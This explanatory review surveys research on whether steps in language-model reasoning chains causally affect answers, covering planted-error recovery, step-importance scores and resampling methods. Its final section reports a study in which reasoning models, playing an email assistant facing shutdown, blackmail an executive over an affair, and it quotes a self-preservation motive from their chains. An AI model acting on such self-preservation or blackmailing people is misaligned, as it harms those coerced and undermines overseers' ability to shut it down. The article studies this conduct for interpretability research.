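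The models recovered from large errors more often than from small ones. Llama-3 70B got the right answer on 32% of the GSM8K problems when 1 was added to a calculated number, and on 79% when 101 was added. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also recovered more often from the larger error on all four datasets. In this setting, small errors that fit the surrounding text were the most likely to be load-bearing.

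### Nine reasoning models

Those were ordinary chat models. In February 2026, von Recum and colleagues published a much larger test on nine open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They cut each model's own chain at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, changed the text in one of seven ways, and had the same model write eight continuations, for a total of 2.9 million.

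The two changes meant to be harmless were a correct next step and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far. Two others added noise, one with random characters and the other with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The remaining three were a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic. Another model, the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote everything except the noise.

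The main measure counts a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations are right. The detailed results are averages, and their spread indicates that they are the share of individual continuations that are right. The table gives these averages for four of the models on mathematics, with the change made 10% and 90% of the way through the chain. The R1-Distill models are small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

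| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Invented fact | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1%, 96.2% | 81.6%, 93.3% | 82.9%, 93.7% | 79.1%, 94.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3%, 99.2% | 91.7%, 99.0% | 94.5%, 99.1% | 77.9%, 96.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0%, 99.8% | 98.8%, 99.7% | 99.0%, 99.7% | 81.3%, 96.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4%, 98.9% | 99.4%, 98.7% | 99.6%, 98.3% | 99.1%, 99.1% |

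In eight of the nine models, more than 91% of continuations were right after a wrong step or an invented fact, wherever the error appeared. The exception was the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but most of its shortfall had little to do with the error, because it also failed in 14.9% of continuations after an early correct step. An early wrong step lowered its accuracy by a further 3.5 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 points in the other eight models.

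Von Recum and colleagues conclude that early interventions do more harm than late ones, but comparing wrong steps with correct ones changes that result. Most models score higher the later the step is inserted, whether it is wrong or correct. In the smallest model, the gap between the two stayed close to three points at all five positions. A model that restarts at 10% has to redo almost the whole solution, and it can fail at that even without a planted error.

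Repeated errors did more damage to small models. On the logic problems, the researchers planted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's from 94.2% to 84.9%. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B were still right 99.1% of the time.

Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, which may make recovery look easier than it is. The filter ensured that the models could do the problems, but it also means that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve every problem given to the 32-billion-parameter ones. Jia and Mu's results suggest that recovery rates could be much lower on harder problems, which a model solves only some of the time.

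Second, some of the planted errors may not have been errors. In the paper's main example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The example of a wrong step is that the new number is 500 plus the original, "which is 12 less than 9 times the original number". This is true and leads directly to the answer, 64. The invented fact in the same example is false, but it contradicts the question, so the model could catch it by checking the question again, as with Yee and colleagues' copying errors.

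### Doubt, paraphrase and length

Models often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right" after an intervention. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify the 20 sentences that followed each intervention. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. This share rose sharply after noise or adversarial text and returned to normal within about five sentences.

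The researchers call doubt a central recovery mechanism, but it was only slightly more common in chains that ended correctly. They tested its effect more directly by adding the word "Wait" after each intervention on the logic problems. When the intervention was the opening of an unrelated chain, inserted at the 10% mark, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems with a majority of right answers by 20.5 percentage points. The gain was about one point or less after wrong steps and invented facts, since most models already recovered from those errors and had little room to improve.

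In most of the models, paraphrasing the chain reduced accuracy more than planting an error did. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got 81.3% of continuations right after the researchers paraphrased the first tenth of its chains, compared with 98.8% after they planted a wrong step at the same point. Paraphrasing barely affected EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B. GPT-5.1 rated 93% of a sample of mathematics paraphrases as equivalent to the originals, so changes in meaning could explain only part of the loss.

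The paraphrases were more assertive than the originals. Only 6.8% of their sentences expressed doubt, and the models continued in that style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next. After a paraphrase, seven of the nine models also wrote chains that were 22% to 62% shorter, plausibly because they checked less and stopped too soon. Adding "Wait" after a paraphrase helped by at most three points, so the missing doubt may be only part of the explanation, although one word is a weak substitute for a cautious style.

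Models also write more when they recover from an error. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's chains grew almost fivefold, but they grew just as much after a correct step from another model, so the error explains little of that growth. The other eight models' chains grew by an average of 16% after a wrong step, 23% after an invented fact and 6% after a correct step. An irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph made their chains 180% longer.

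### The dispute over early and late errors

The findings of two other papers conflict with these results and with each other. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that reasoning models are much worse at correcting themselves than people think, especially at the start of their reasoning. They define a step as all the text up to the next "Alternatively", so a first step can run to thousands of tokens.

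They began with natural chains, 64 for each of 60 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. They cut each chain after its first step and made the model answer at once. When that early answer was wrong, the full chain's accuracy was 40 points lower on average. This is a correlation, and an early answer can be wrong simply because the first step is unfinished. A hard question could also make both answers wrong, but difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 33 points among the easier questions and 43 among the hardest.

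In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues took reasoning chains that had ended correctly and used the summary the model wrote after its reasoning as a new first step. They removed the sentences that stated the answer, and in one version changed any remaining mention of it by 1 or 10. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 94.8% of the time after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

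Von Recum and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as one of nine models, and it got 98.4% right after an invented fact at the 10% mark. The choice of model therefore cannot explain the conflict. Difficulty alone cannot explain it either, because the same model did well on the AIME questions when the first step was correct. Both experiments required a number, so the answer format was also much the same.

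The main difference is in the planted text. Liao and colleagues gave the model a nearly complete solution with the wrong result. In the pencil problem, the chain might start with "12 × 8 = 96, 96 + 6 = 102, and half of that is 52". The error is in the last step of the argument, even though it comes at the beginning of the text. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then wrote only about 1,100 tokens, compared with about 950 after the correct version, so it seems to have treated the problem as nearly finished. That cannot fully explain the result for Qwen3-8B, which wrote about 8,000 tokens in both cases.

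When Liao and colleagues used genuine wrong starts, accuracy fell much less. They built a benchmark of 53 competition questions, each paired with a first step by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that had led to a wrong early answer. They discarded any step from which either that model or its 14-billion-parameter version reached the right answer. This selection favors steps that do lasting harm, the opposite of von Recum and colleagues' selection. Yet most of the eight models tested were only 3.7 to 11.4 points less accurate with the bad start than with the question alone, and Qwen3-235B-A22B was no less accurate. The questions were hard enough that even this model solved only 47.2% of them, so weaker models had less accuracy to lose.

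Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *ASCoT*, that late errors do more damage. They planted errors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct chains for GSM8K problems by changing a number or reversing an operation, such as turning a plus into a minus. In four-step chains, a wrong number lowered accuracy by 14.6 points at step 2, 29.6 at step 3 and 51.7 at step 4. In three-step chains, a reversed operation lowered it by 17.9 points at step 2 and 56.8 at step 3. They do not report results for step 1, so these figures don't show whether the first step is special.

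A theory with repair predicts this pattern. Each additional step after the error reduced its effect to between about 0.3 and 0.6 of its previous size. In the recursion from the previous section, that factor is c − r, so the chance of repair at each step would be between 0.4 and 0.7. At the final step, the altered number may also be the answer itself.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that reversed operations are more harmful than wrong numbers, but they planted the two kinds of error in chains of different lengths. The comparison is fairest at the last step, where reversed operations caused a drop of 44.0 points in two-step chains and 56.8 points in three-step chains. Wrong numbers at the last step of four-step chains caused a drop of 51.7 points, which is between the two.

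The type of model probably explains much of the difference in overall recovery. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model that finishes these problems in a few steps, while a reasoning model can write a long check even 90% of the way through its original chain. By that point its text may also contain the right answer. An error's position therefore reflects both how much the model will still write and how much of the surviving text supports the right answer. No study here varied these separately while keeping the model and the error the same.

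### Noticed, ignored or never needed

Counting the answers that survive a planted error does not show why they survive. The model may have noticed the error, ignored the written step and worked from something else, or never needed the step. Yee and colleagues ruled out the last possibility by checking that every altered number mattered. Von Recum and colleagues asked for wrong steps that would mislead the model, but a model could often finish the problem without using the wrong step it was given.

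It is harder to tell whether a model noticed a planted error or ignored it. When Yee and colleagues added 1 to a calculated number, Claude 3 Opus still got the right answer on 58% to 68% of problems, depending on the dataset, but it visibly repaired the error on fewer than 5%. In the other recoveries, the right value appeared later with no clear explanation. The model might have detected the error without mentioning it, or it might have calculated the value without using the written one.

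A model may also recover without being able to say where the error is. Von Recum and colleagues separately asked their models to locate the first mistake in a chain. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B found it in only 31.4% of the logical deduction chains. On the main experiment's logic problems, which included logical deduction, it answered correctly 98.9% of the time after a planted wrong step. The two tests use different chains, but the gap suggests that many of the correct answers don't depend on accurately locating the error.

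Planted errors may also be easier for a model to spot than its own. When Yee and colleagues randomly replaced ten letters or other non-numerical characters before the wrong number, Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate rose from 62–70% to at least 98% on every dataset, even though the typos contained no information about the right number. If typos can make a model more likely to recover from an error, a step in another model's style might do the same. Off-policy edits, which the model would not have written itself, could therefore make its errors seem more inert than they are.

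Experimenters usually plant errors in chains for problems that the model has just solved, whereas a model's own errors are more likely on problems that it cannot solve reliably. Planted errors may also differ in kind from the model's own. Yee and colleagues examined 74 natural GPT-4 chains with incorrect reasoning and found only seven in which the model had made a calculation error and carried it forward.

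Data from the construction of Liao and colleagues' benchmark give a rough idea of how often models recover from natural errors. Before the last round of filtering, the benchmark had 495 first steps that had led R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to a wrong early answer. When that model and the 14-billion-parameter one each continued from these steps, at least one reached the right answer in 194 cases, or 39%. Some of the steps were probably unfinished rather than wrong, and the models might have failed on many of these competition questions anyway. Even so, 39% for two models together is far below the 98% that the smaller one reached alone after an invented fact.

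## Altering a chain and asking for the answer

In the experiments above, the model wrote the rest of the chain after the planted error, so it had a chance to correct it. Researchers can remove that chance by altering a finished chain, or cutting it off partway, and making the model answer at once. This shows how the model uses the text it has been given, but not what it would have written next.

The two designs can give different results for the same error. If the 96 in the pencil chain is changed to 98, a model that continues from there may end at 52, which would make the error load-bearing. A model that reads the whole altered chain can still copy the 51 from its last line, and the error would then be inert.

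### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each sentence of a chain by how much it affects an immediate answer. They cut the chain after the sentence, add the words "The final result is", and record the model's confidence in the answer it gives after its full original chain. Then they raise or lower the numbers in the sentence by 1, 2 or 3 and record the confidence again. If the sentence contains no numbers, they delete it instead.

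They make this comparison twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. Write q for the question, s for the step, s′ for its altered version, C for the original earlier steps and C′ for the altered ones. The two treatment effects are

Necessity = P(y* | q, C, s) − P(y* | q, C, s′)

Sufficiency = P(y* | q, C′, s) − P(y* | q, C′, s′)

and the True-Thinking Score, or TTS, is

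TTS = ½ × (|Necessity| + |Sufficiency|)

The step 102 ÷ 2 = 51 can serve as an example, with invented numbers. When the earlier steps correctly give 96 and 102, the model can halve 102 by itself, so changing the step to 102 ÷ 2 = 53 lowers its confidence in 51 only from 0.98 to 0.90, a necessity of 0.08. When the earlier steps are wrong, the model has little besides this step to rely on, and the same change lowers its confidence from 0.85 to 0.05, a sufficiency of 0.80. The TTS is therefore 0.44. Testing the step only with intact context would have made it look nearly decorative.

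The score uses absolute values, so a step that raises the confidence in y* by 0.3 scores the same as one that lowers it by 0.3. Zhao and colleagues chose this to measure how much the model uses a step, whether the step helps or harms. A false step that misleads the model can therefore score as high as a correct step that leads to the answer.

Restoring the sign would not be enough to identify load-bearing errors. The reference answer y* is the model's own, so in a chain that ends in 52, a step that supports 52 counts as helpful whether or not 52 is correct. The alteration also usually replaces one wrong number with another. If a chain contains 12 × 8 = 98, the altered version may contain 99 or 95, and will contain the correct value, 96, only by luck. A high score therefore shows that the number affects the answer, but not whether correcting it would change the answer.

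Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its TTS is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it moves the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had a smaller share of decorative steps, although Kimi-K2.6 had a larger share than Nemotron3-Super-120B despite being several times its size. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, and some were checks. In one case, Nemotron3-Nano simplified an expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the numbers in the check changed its confidence in cot x by less than one part in 100 billion.

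A few steps had very large effects. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, but 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

The early cut probably accounts for some of the low scores. If a model has to answer after the first line of its reasoning on a hard problem, its confidence in the eventual answer will be close to zero whether that line is right or wrong, so the line will score near zero even if everything later depends on it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher. A low TTS therefore means that a step has little effect on an immediate answer, but the model may still have needed it to solve the problem.

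Pruning tests many steps together. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains on MATH and had the model answer from the rest. The model largely kept its accuracy, whereas accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. This shows that the scores help identify the steps the model needs to answer. But if a pruned chain still states the answer, the model could answer correctly with most of the argument missing.

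The paper's table also shows that training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on pruned chains cut the length of its reasoning by one-third, from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. The paper reports a 66% cut, but 66% is roughly the share of tokens that remained.

### Scores from rewriting and from removal

Yu and colleagues proposed a related score in June 2025, the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a given step, it is the probability that the original chain leads to the right answer and a chain with that step replaced does not. If the original chain always leads to the right answer, this simplifies to

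1 − P(right answer | chain with the step replaced)

Yu and colleagues estimate it by having a model rewrite everything after the replaced step several times. Like the experiments in the previous section, the score therefore measures the model's chance of recovery, not only how it reads a fixed text. The earlier steps always stay intact, so Zhao and colleagues argue that the score corresponds only to the necessity half of the TTS. A second model grades each rewritten chain on its coherence and logic as well as its answer, so a step can count as necessary because the rewritten argument is poor, even if the rewritten chain reaches the right answer.

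Yu and colleagues used the score to prune chains generated by QwQ-32B-Preview. The average chain shrank from 50 steps to 11 on 500 MATH problems, but only from 109 to 77 on AIME. Chains for harder problems seem to have fewer removable steps. Accuracy rose in both cases, but the pruning procedure checks chains against the correct answer, so that gain is weak evidence that shorter chains are better.

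Both scores ask only about the final answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also measure how each part of a chain affects every later part. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one unit at a time, such as a step or a sentence of the question, and computes the average log-probability per token of each later unit as originally written. It then fits a linear model:

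log-probability of unit t ≈ γ_t + the sum of β_(τ,t) over all earlier units τ that are present

The coefficient β_(τ,t) is the influence of unit τ on unit t, and γ_t is a constant. If units are removed one at a time and the fit has no further constraints, β_(τ,t) is the drop in the log-probability of t when τ is missing. The pencil chain would have one number for the effect of the first step on the second and another for its effect on the last. The model reads each altered chain once and never writes new text, so the method takes much less compute than sampling rollouts.

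To test the rankings, Wei and colleagues removed the units that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of the target unit fell. AttriCoT beat its closest rival, an earlier masking method, in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, the margin over the better version of that method was between 3% and 19%. But the test suits AttriCoT because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT fits.

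The influence of one step on the next can help trace how an error spread. If removing 12 × 8 = 98 makes the later 104 much less likely, the model was probably using the 98 to write it. But AttriCoT assesses only the text that the model wrote. Removing a step could make the exact wording of the next one unlikely without changing the final answer. Deleting a wrong step also differs from correcting it, because deletion removes whatever was right in the step too.

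### The answer line

Tests that alter part of a finished chain and leave the rest in place have a more basic problem. Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is 51", and changing the end of the chain changes that line too. If accuracy then falls, the model may have relied on the last steps of the reasoning, or it may just have copied the last number. Garcia (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations in *The Last Word Often Wins*.

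Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B worked solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted a third of each solution at a time by changing numbers and operations. Corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy, but corrupting the last third reduced it from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed the answer line and left the reasoning in place, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

Garcia describes this as a matched comparison, but the detailed tables give the first result for 100 problems and the second for 300. The tables are also inconsistent about whether the answer line was replaced with a neutral sentence or with one saying the calculation would be verified, which might prompt the model to look for mistakes. These flaws are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Among 76 problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved with or without the answer line, the drop shrank from 0.97 to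 0.11. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH, it shrank from 0.63 to 0.03.

In another experiment, Garcia combined correct or corrupted steps with a right or wrong answer line. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer on 300 problems.

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct steps** | 100% | 40% |
| **Corrupted steps** | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the steps lowered the score by only 5 points when the answer line was right, but by 38 points when it was wrong. So the model did use the steps, but a correct answer line masked most of their effect.

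The cell with correct steps and a wrong answer line directly tests whether the model follows the steps or the line. Garcia repeated it with larger models, using two versions of the wrong line, one more forceful than the other. The table shows how often each model gave the line's answer.

| Model | Ordinary line | Forceful line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Not reported | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 100% |
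| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% | Not reported |
| Mistral-7B | Not reported | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not reported | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6% | 17.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-14B | Not reported | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | Not reported |

The 100% for Qwen2.5-7B ignores minus signs the model wrongly added to many answers, but it got none of the problems right whether or not those signs are counted. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the effect of the ordinary line almost disappears between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The largest model could solve 30% of the problems without a chain, but this does not explain its resistance, because it followed the wrong line on only 1.4% of the others. At 14 billion parameters, the results depend heavily on the model and the wording. Garcia did not test the largest current models.

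The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it to a header above the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it on only 2% of problems. Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow users' requests, does not seem to be why the model follows the wrong answer, since the version of Qwen2.5-7B without this tuning followed the ordinary line even more often, on 90% of problems.

These results don't show that the models decide on an answer before they reason. When Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B after the first step of its own chain and asked for the answer, it was right on 2% of problems, compared with 56% when it finished the chain, so it needed the steps to reach an answer. But when it later read its own correct chains with a wrong last line, it followed that line 69% of the time.

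Garcia proposes three controls:

- Give the model the question without a chain. If it does about as well as with the chain, an altered step can look inert simply because the model never needed the chain.
- Record where each chain states its answer, and repeat the test with that statement removed.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, since a test at one position cannot separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer line.

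The first control would help to interpret a result on cutting chains short. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took correct chains by four reasoning models and made each model answer after each step. Depending on the model and the dataset, an average of 61% to 93% of the steps came after the model first gave the right answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the typical chain needed only one step. But the measure starts at one step, so it cannot show whether that step helped or the model could have solved the problem from the question alone. When GPT-4o-mini read the same partial chains, the share of unneeded steps was lower, at 31% to 60%.

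Garcia also presents the corruption experiment as a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' 2023 protocol. But in Lanham and colleagues' mistake test, the model rewrites everything after the mistake, so the old answer line is removed. The criticism therefore does not directly apply to that test or to the other experiments in which a model continues from an error.

This applies only partly to the True-Thinking Score. The chain stops at the altered step, so the model can't copy the answer from a later line. But if a step states the answer just before the words "The final result is", the model can easily copy it from there, and some of the rare high scores may belong to such steps. Zhao and colleagues could check this by comparing the scores of steps that state the final answer with the scores of steps that don't.

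The criticism does not apply to all the evidence that earlier steps can matter. Garcia also built 60 problems whose chains define the important quantities at the start and never state the answer at the end. Corrupting the first third reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, well below the 23% it got from the question alone. Corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 70%, a difference that could be chance. But when corrupting the end of a chain causes a large drop, that does not show that important reasoning happens there, at least for small and medium-sized models reading chains with an answer line.

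### Steps that matter together

Low scores for single steps are also hard to interpret, even without an answer line. With that line removed, corrupting the first, middle or last third of the GSM8K chains lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 2, 6 and 4 points respectively, or 12 in total. But the model got only 6% right from the question alone, so the chain as a whole raised its accuracy by about 90 points.

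The gap arises because a chain contains the same information more than once. If the step 12 × 8 = 96 is missing, the model can get the 96 from the next line, 96 + 6 = 102. If that next line is missing instead, the model can add the 6 itself. Each step therefore has a score near zero, but removing both may leave the model without the information it needs. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing a single step made no meaningful difference in the vast majority of cases, and gives the same explanation.

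One large study appears to contradict this. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from chains by 16 models. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, this changed fewer than 9% of answers on GSM8K. For o4-mini it changed 88%, and for two DeepSeek-R1 models more than 90%. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on their individual steps.

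The results for o4-mini are suspicious, however. On a task that asks whether a film review is positive or negative, a single sentence from its chain led to the original answer only 1.6% of the time, while guessing would have matched about half the time. Missing or unreadable replies would produce both this low figure and the high share of changed answers, so the results are weak evidence that each step was necessary.

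Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide credit among players, can account for redundant steps. A step's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the steps to an empty chain. Suppose that either of two steps is enough for the right answer. Removing one at a time gives both a score of 0. When the steps are added instead, whichever comes first raises the chance of success from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

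A 2023 experiment applied this to the numbers in three OpenAI models' chains by blanking out different combinations of them. In its main example, GPT-4's later numbers depended on a wider spread of earlier ones than the two older models' did. Removing one number at a time would therefore probably understate such shared influence more in GPT-4 than in the older models, although one example is weak evidence.

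An exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it has to consider every subset of steps, and a chain of 30 steps has more than a billion subsets. *SalaMAnder* (2025) reduces the computation by treating whole mathematical expressions as units and sampling combinations of them. Many of the subsets are also strange texts, such as a chain that halves 102 without saying where the 102 came from, and a model's response to them may reveal little about how it reads a normal chain.

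AttriCoT can use removals of several units at once. Wei and colleagues tried adding removals of pairs, which improved its results by about 1% at most. But its linear model adds up the separate effects of steps, so it cannot represent a pair in which either step alone is enough. The small gain therefore does not show that such pairs are rare.

Similarly, if a chain repeats a wrong number, correcting only its first appearance may leave the answer unchanged even when the answer depends on that number. This is another reason to rerun the later steps after a correction.

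## Resampling the chain from each step

Resampling avoids the problem of leftover text because the model rewrites everything after the point under study. Researchers cut a chain just before a step and sample many rollouts, then cut it just after the step and sample many more. If both sets of rollouts end in much the same answers, the step made little difference. Researchers don't have to plant an error, so the method also works on the model's own mistakes.

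### Value, advantage and counterfactual importance

The basic measures come from reinforcement learning, where some training methods also use them as rewards. Write h for the question and all the text before a step s. The value V(h) is the probability that a rollout from h succeeds, and Q(h, s) is the probability that it succeeds if s comes next. The step's advantage is the difference:

A(h, s) = Q(h, s) − V(h)

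Success usually means reaching the right answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses self-advantage, which instead defines success as reaching the original chain's answer, right or wrong. If a chain ends in the wrong answer, 52, a slip that leads to 52 has a negative advantage but a positive self-advantage.

Suppose a model starts the pencil problem with 12 × 8 = 96 in 90% of rollouts and with 12 × 8 = 98 in the other 10%. It reaches 51 in 95% of rollouts after the 96 and in 45% after the 98. The value before the step is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. The advantage of the 98 is 0.45 − 0.90 = −0.45, and the advantage of the 96 is 0.95 − 0.90 = +0.05.

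The 96 scores low because the model would probably have written it anyway. One remedy is to compare a step only with its alternatives. Du and colleagues prove that this leave-one-out advantage equals A / (1 − π), where π is the probability that the model writes that step. The result is 0.05 / 0.1 = +0.50 for the 96 and −0.45 / 0.9 = −0.50 for the 98. They did not use this measure on real chains because it is hard to decide whether two differently worded steps count as the same.

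Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, make that decision with a similarity score. Their measure, counterfactual importance, compares the answers that follow a sentence with the answers from rollouts whose next sentence had a different meaning:

importance(s) = D_KL[ P(answer | h, next sentence unlike s) ‖ P(answer | h, s) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p × ln(p / q) over all answers, where p and q are an answer's probabilities in the two distributions. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If every failed rollout in the pencil example ends in 52, and the 96 and the 98 count as different sentences, the importance is 0.98 for the 96 and 0.59 for the 98.

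Both numbers are positive, although one step hurts and the other helps. Du and colleagues object that the divergence doesn't show this difference, and that it can rise merely because probability moves between two irrelevant answers. The similarity score also makes errors harder to study. Bogdan and colleagues count two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8, the median in their data. "12 × 8 = 98" and "12 × 8 = 96" differ by only one digit, so they would probably count as the same sentence. The measure would then leave out the rollouts in which the model avoided the mistake.

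### Why plans outrank calculations

Bogdan and colleagues mainly studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, which left room for a step to change the answer. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, giving 20 chains that averaged 144 sentences. They sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence, excluding the last part of each chain, where more than 98% of rollouts already gave the same answer.

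They also stopped the model after each sentence of the same chains and made it complete the words "Therefore, the final answer is". Calculations changed these forced answers most. With resampling, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which the model backtracked, while calculations and recalled facts ranked lower. The resampling results were similar for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

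The pencil chain shows why the two methods disagree. Suppose the model writes "First I'll work out how many pencils are in the boxes" and then 12 × 8 = 96. If it has to answer right after the plan, it has no total to work from, so its answers change once the 96 appears. If it can continue, it nearly always calculates 96 anyway, so the rollouts end the same way whether they start before or after the calculation. Resampling therefore credits the plan, provided the model might have chosen a different one.

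This ranking does not show that mistakes in calculations are harmless. It averages over all calculations, most of which are presumably correct and predictable, so a rare mistake could have a large negative advantage and barely affect the average.

### An error of one bit

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The model used the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits and multiplied 5 × 4 to get 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero does not count, so the answer is 19.

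The accuracy of the rollouts fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12. The model made its mistake over several sentences, proposing the multiplication in sentence 3, calculating 20 in sentence 8, defending the rule in sentence 10 and restating the result in sentence 11. In sentence 13 it suggested converting the number to decimal instead, and accuracy rose sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2^18 and 2^19 and therefore needs 19 bits. Sentence 13 itself contains no calculation and does not mention the zero. Forcing an answer there does not reveal its importance, because the only answer in the text so far is 20.

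Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that the model sampled in place of sentence 13. Two also proposed converting the number, and they led to the right answer. The other three led to wrong answers. One of these three gave the first digit as 0110, which shows the leading zero.

The 20 was load-bearing when the model wrote it, because it lowered the chance of a right answer. The model later repaired the error. The 20 also made the chain longer, because the model returned to it in sentences 42, 64 and 68 and redid the whole decimal conversion. The rollouts did not all end in 19 until after sentence 73.

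Bogdan and colleagues also looked for important sentences by examining the model's attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on each earlier one. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences of the chain. These heads attended most to sentences containing plans, doubts or checks of earlier work, and little to calculations. But the attention a sentence received from them was only weakly related to its measured effect on later sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.22.

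Disabling the 512 heads with the most concentrated attention, out of the model's 1,920, cut its accuracy on 32 problems from 64.1% to 27.7%. Disabling 512 other heads, matched by layer as far as possible, cut it to 37.3%. These receiver heads therefore matter more than the others, but the model depends heavily on both.

Attention alone does not show that one sentence affected another, so the researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. In the 66666 chain, blocking attention to sentence 12, which expresses doubt, linked it to the statement in sentence 43 that the answer is now 19 and to the explanation in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. The results correlated with resampling at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention puts the model in a state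 that doesn't occur in ordinary use, which may distort the measured links.

### Content that comes back

Replacing a sentence once can understate its effect, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures a sentence's resilience, which is the number of rounds of resampling that its content survives. The first round resamples from the sentence's position and searches the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, the next round resamples from the match's position.

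They then calculate importance using only the rollouts in which the content never returns:

importance++(s) = D_KL[ P(answer | h, nothing like s from here on) ‖ P(answer | h, s) ]

Their main test involved a decision rather than a calculation. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that an executive will shut it down at 5 p.m. and that the executive is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence.

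Some sentences stated a motive of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Their content disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than the content of any other kind of sentence. When this content was removed completely, the distribution of outcomes changed by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of two to four percentage points for two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Without the correction for returning content, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important.

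The remark about survival had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, though someone reading these chains could easily take it as the reason. An obvious false statement in a mathematical chain could have just as little effect. But the result concerns only the written sentences. The shutdown is already described in the prompt, so a motive could influence the decision without appearing in the chain. Macar and colleagues accept that their tests cannot settle whether self-preservation plays a part inside the model.

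They also compared on-policy and off-policy edits in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or another reason to reconsider. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy edits, they sampled sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

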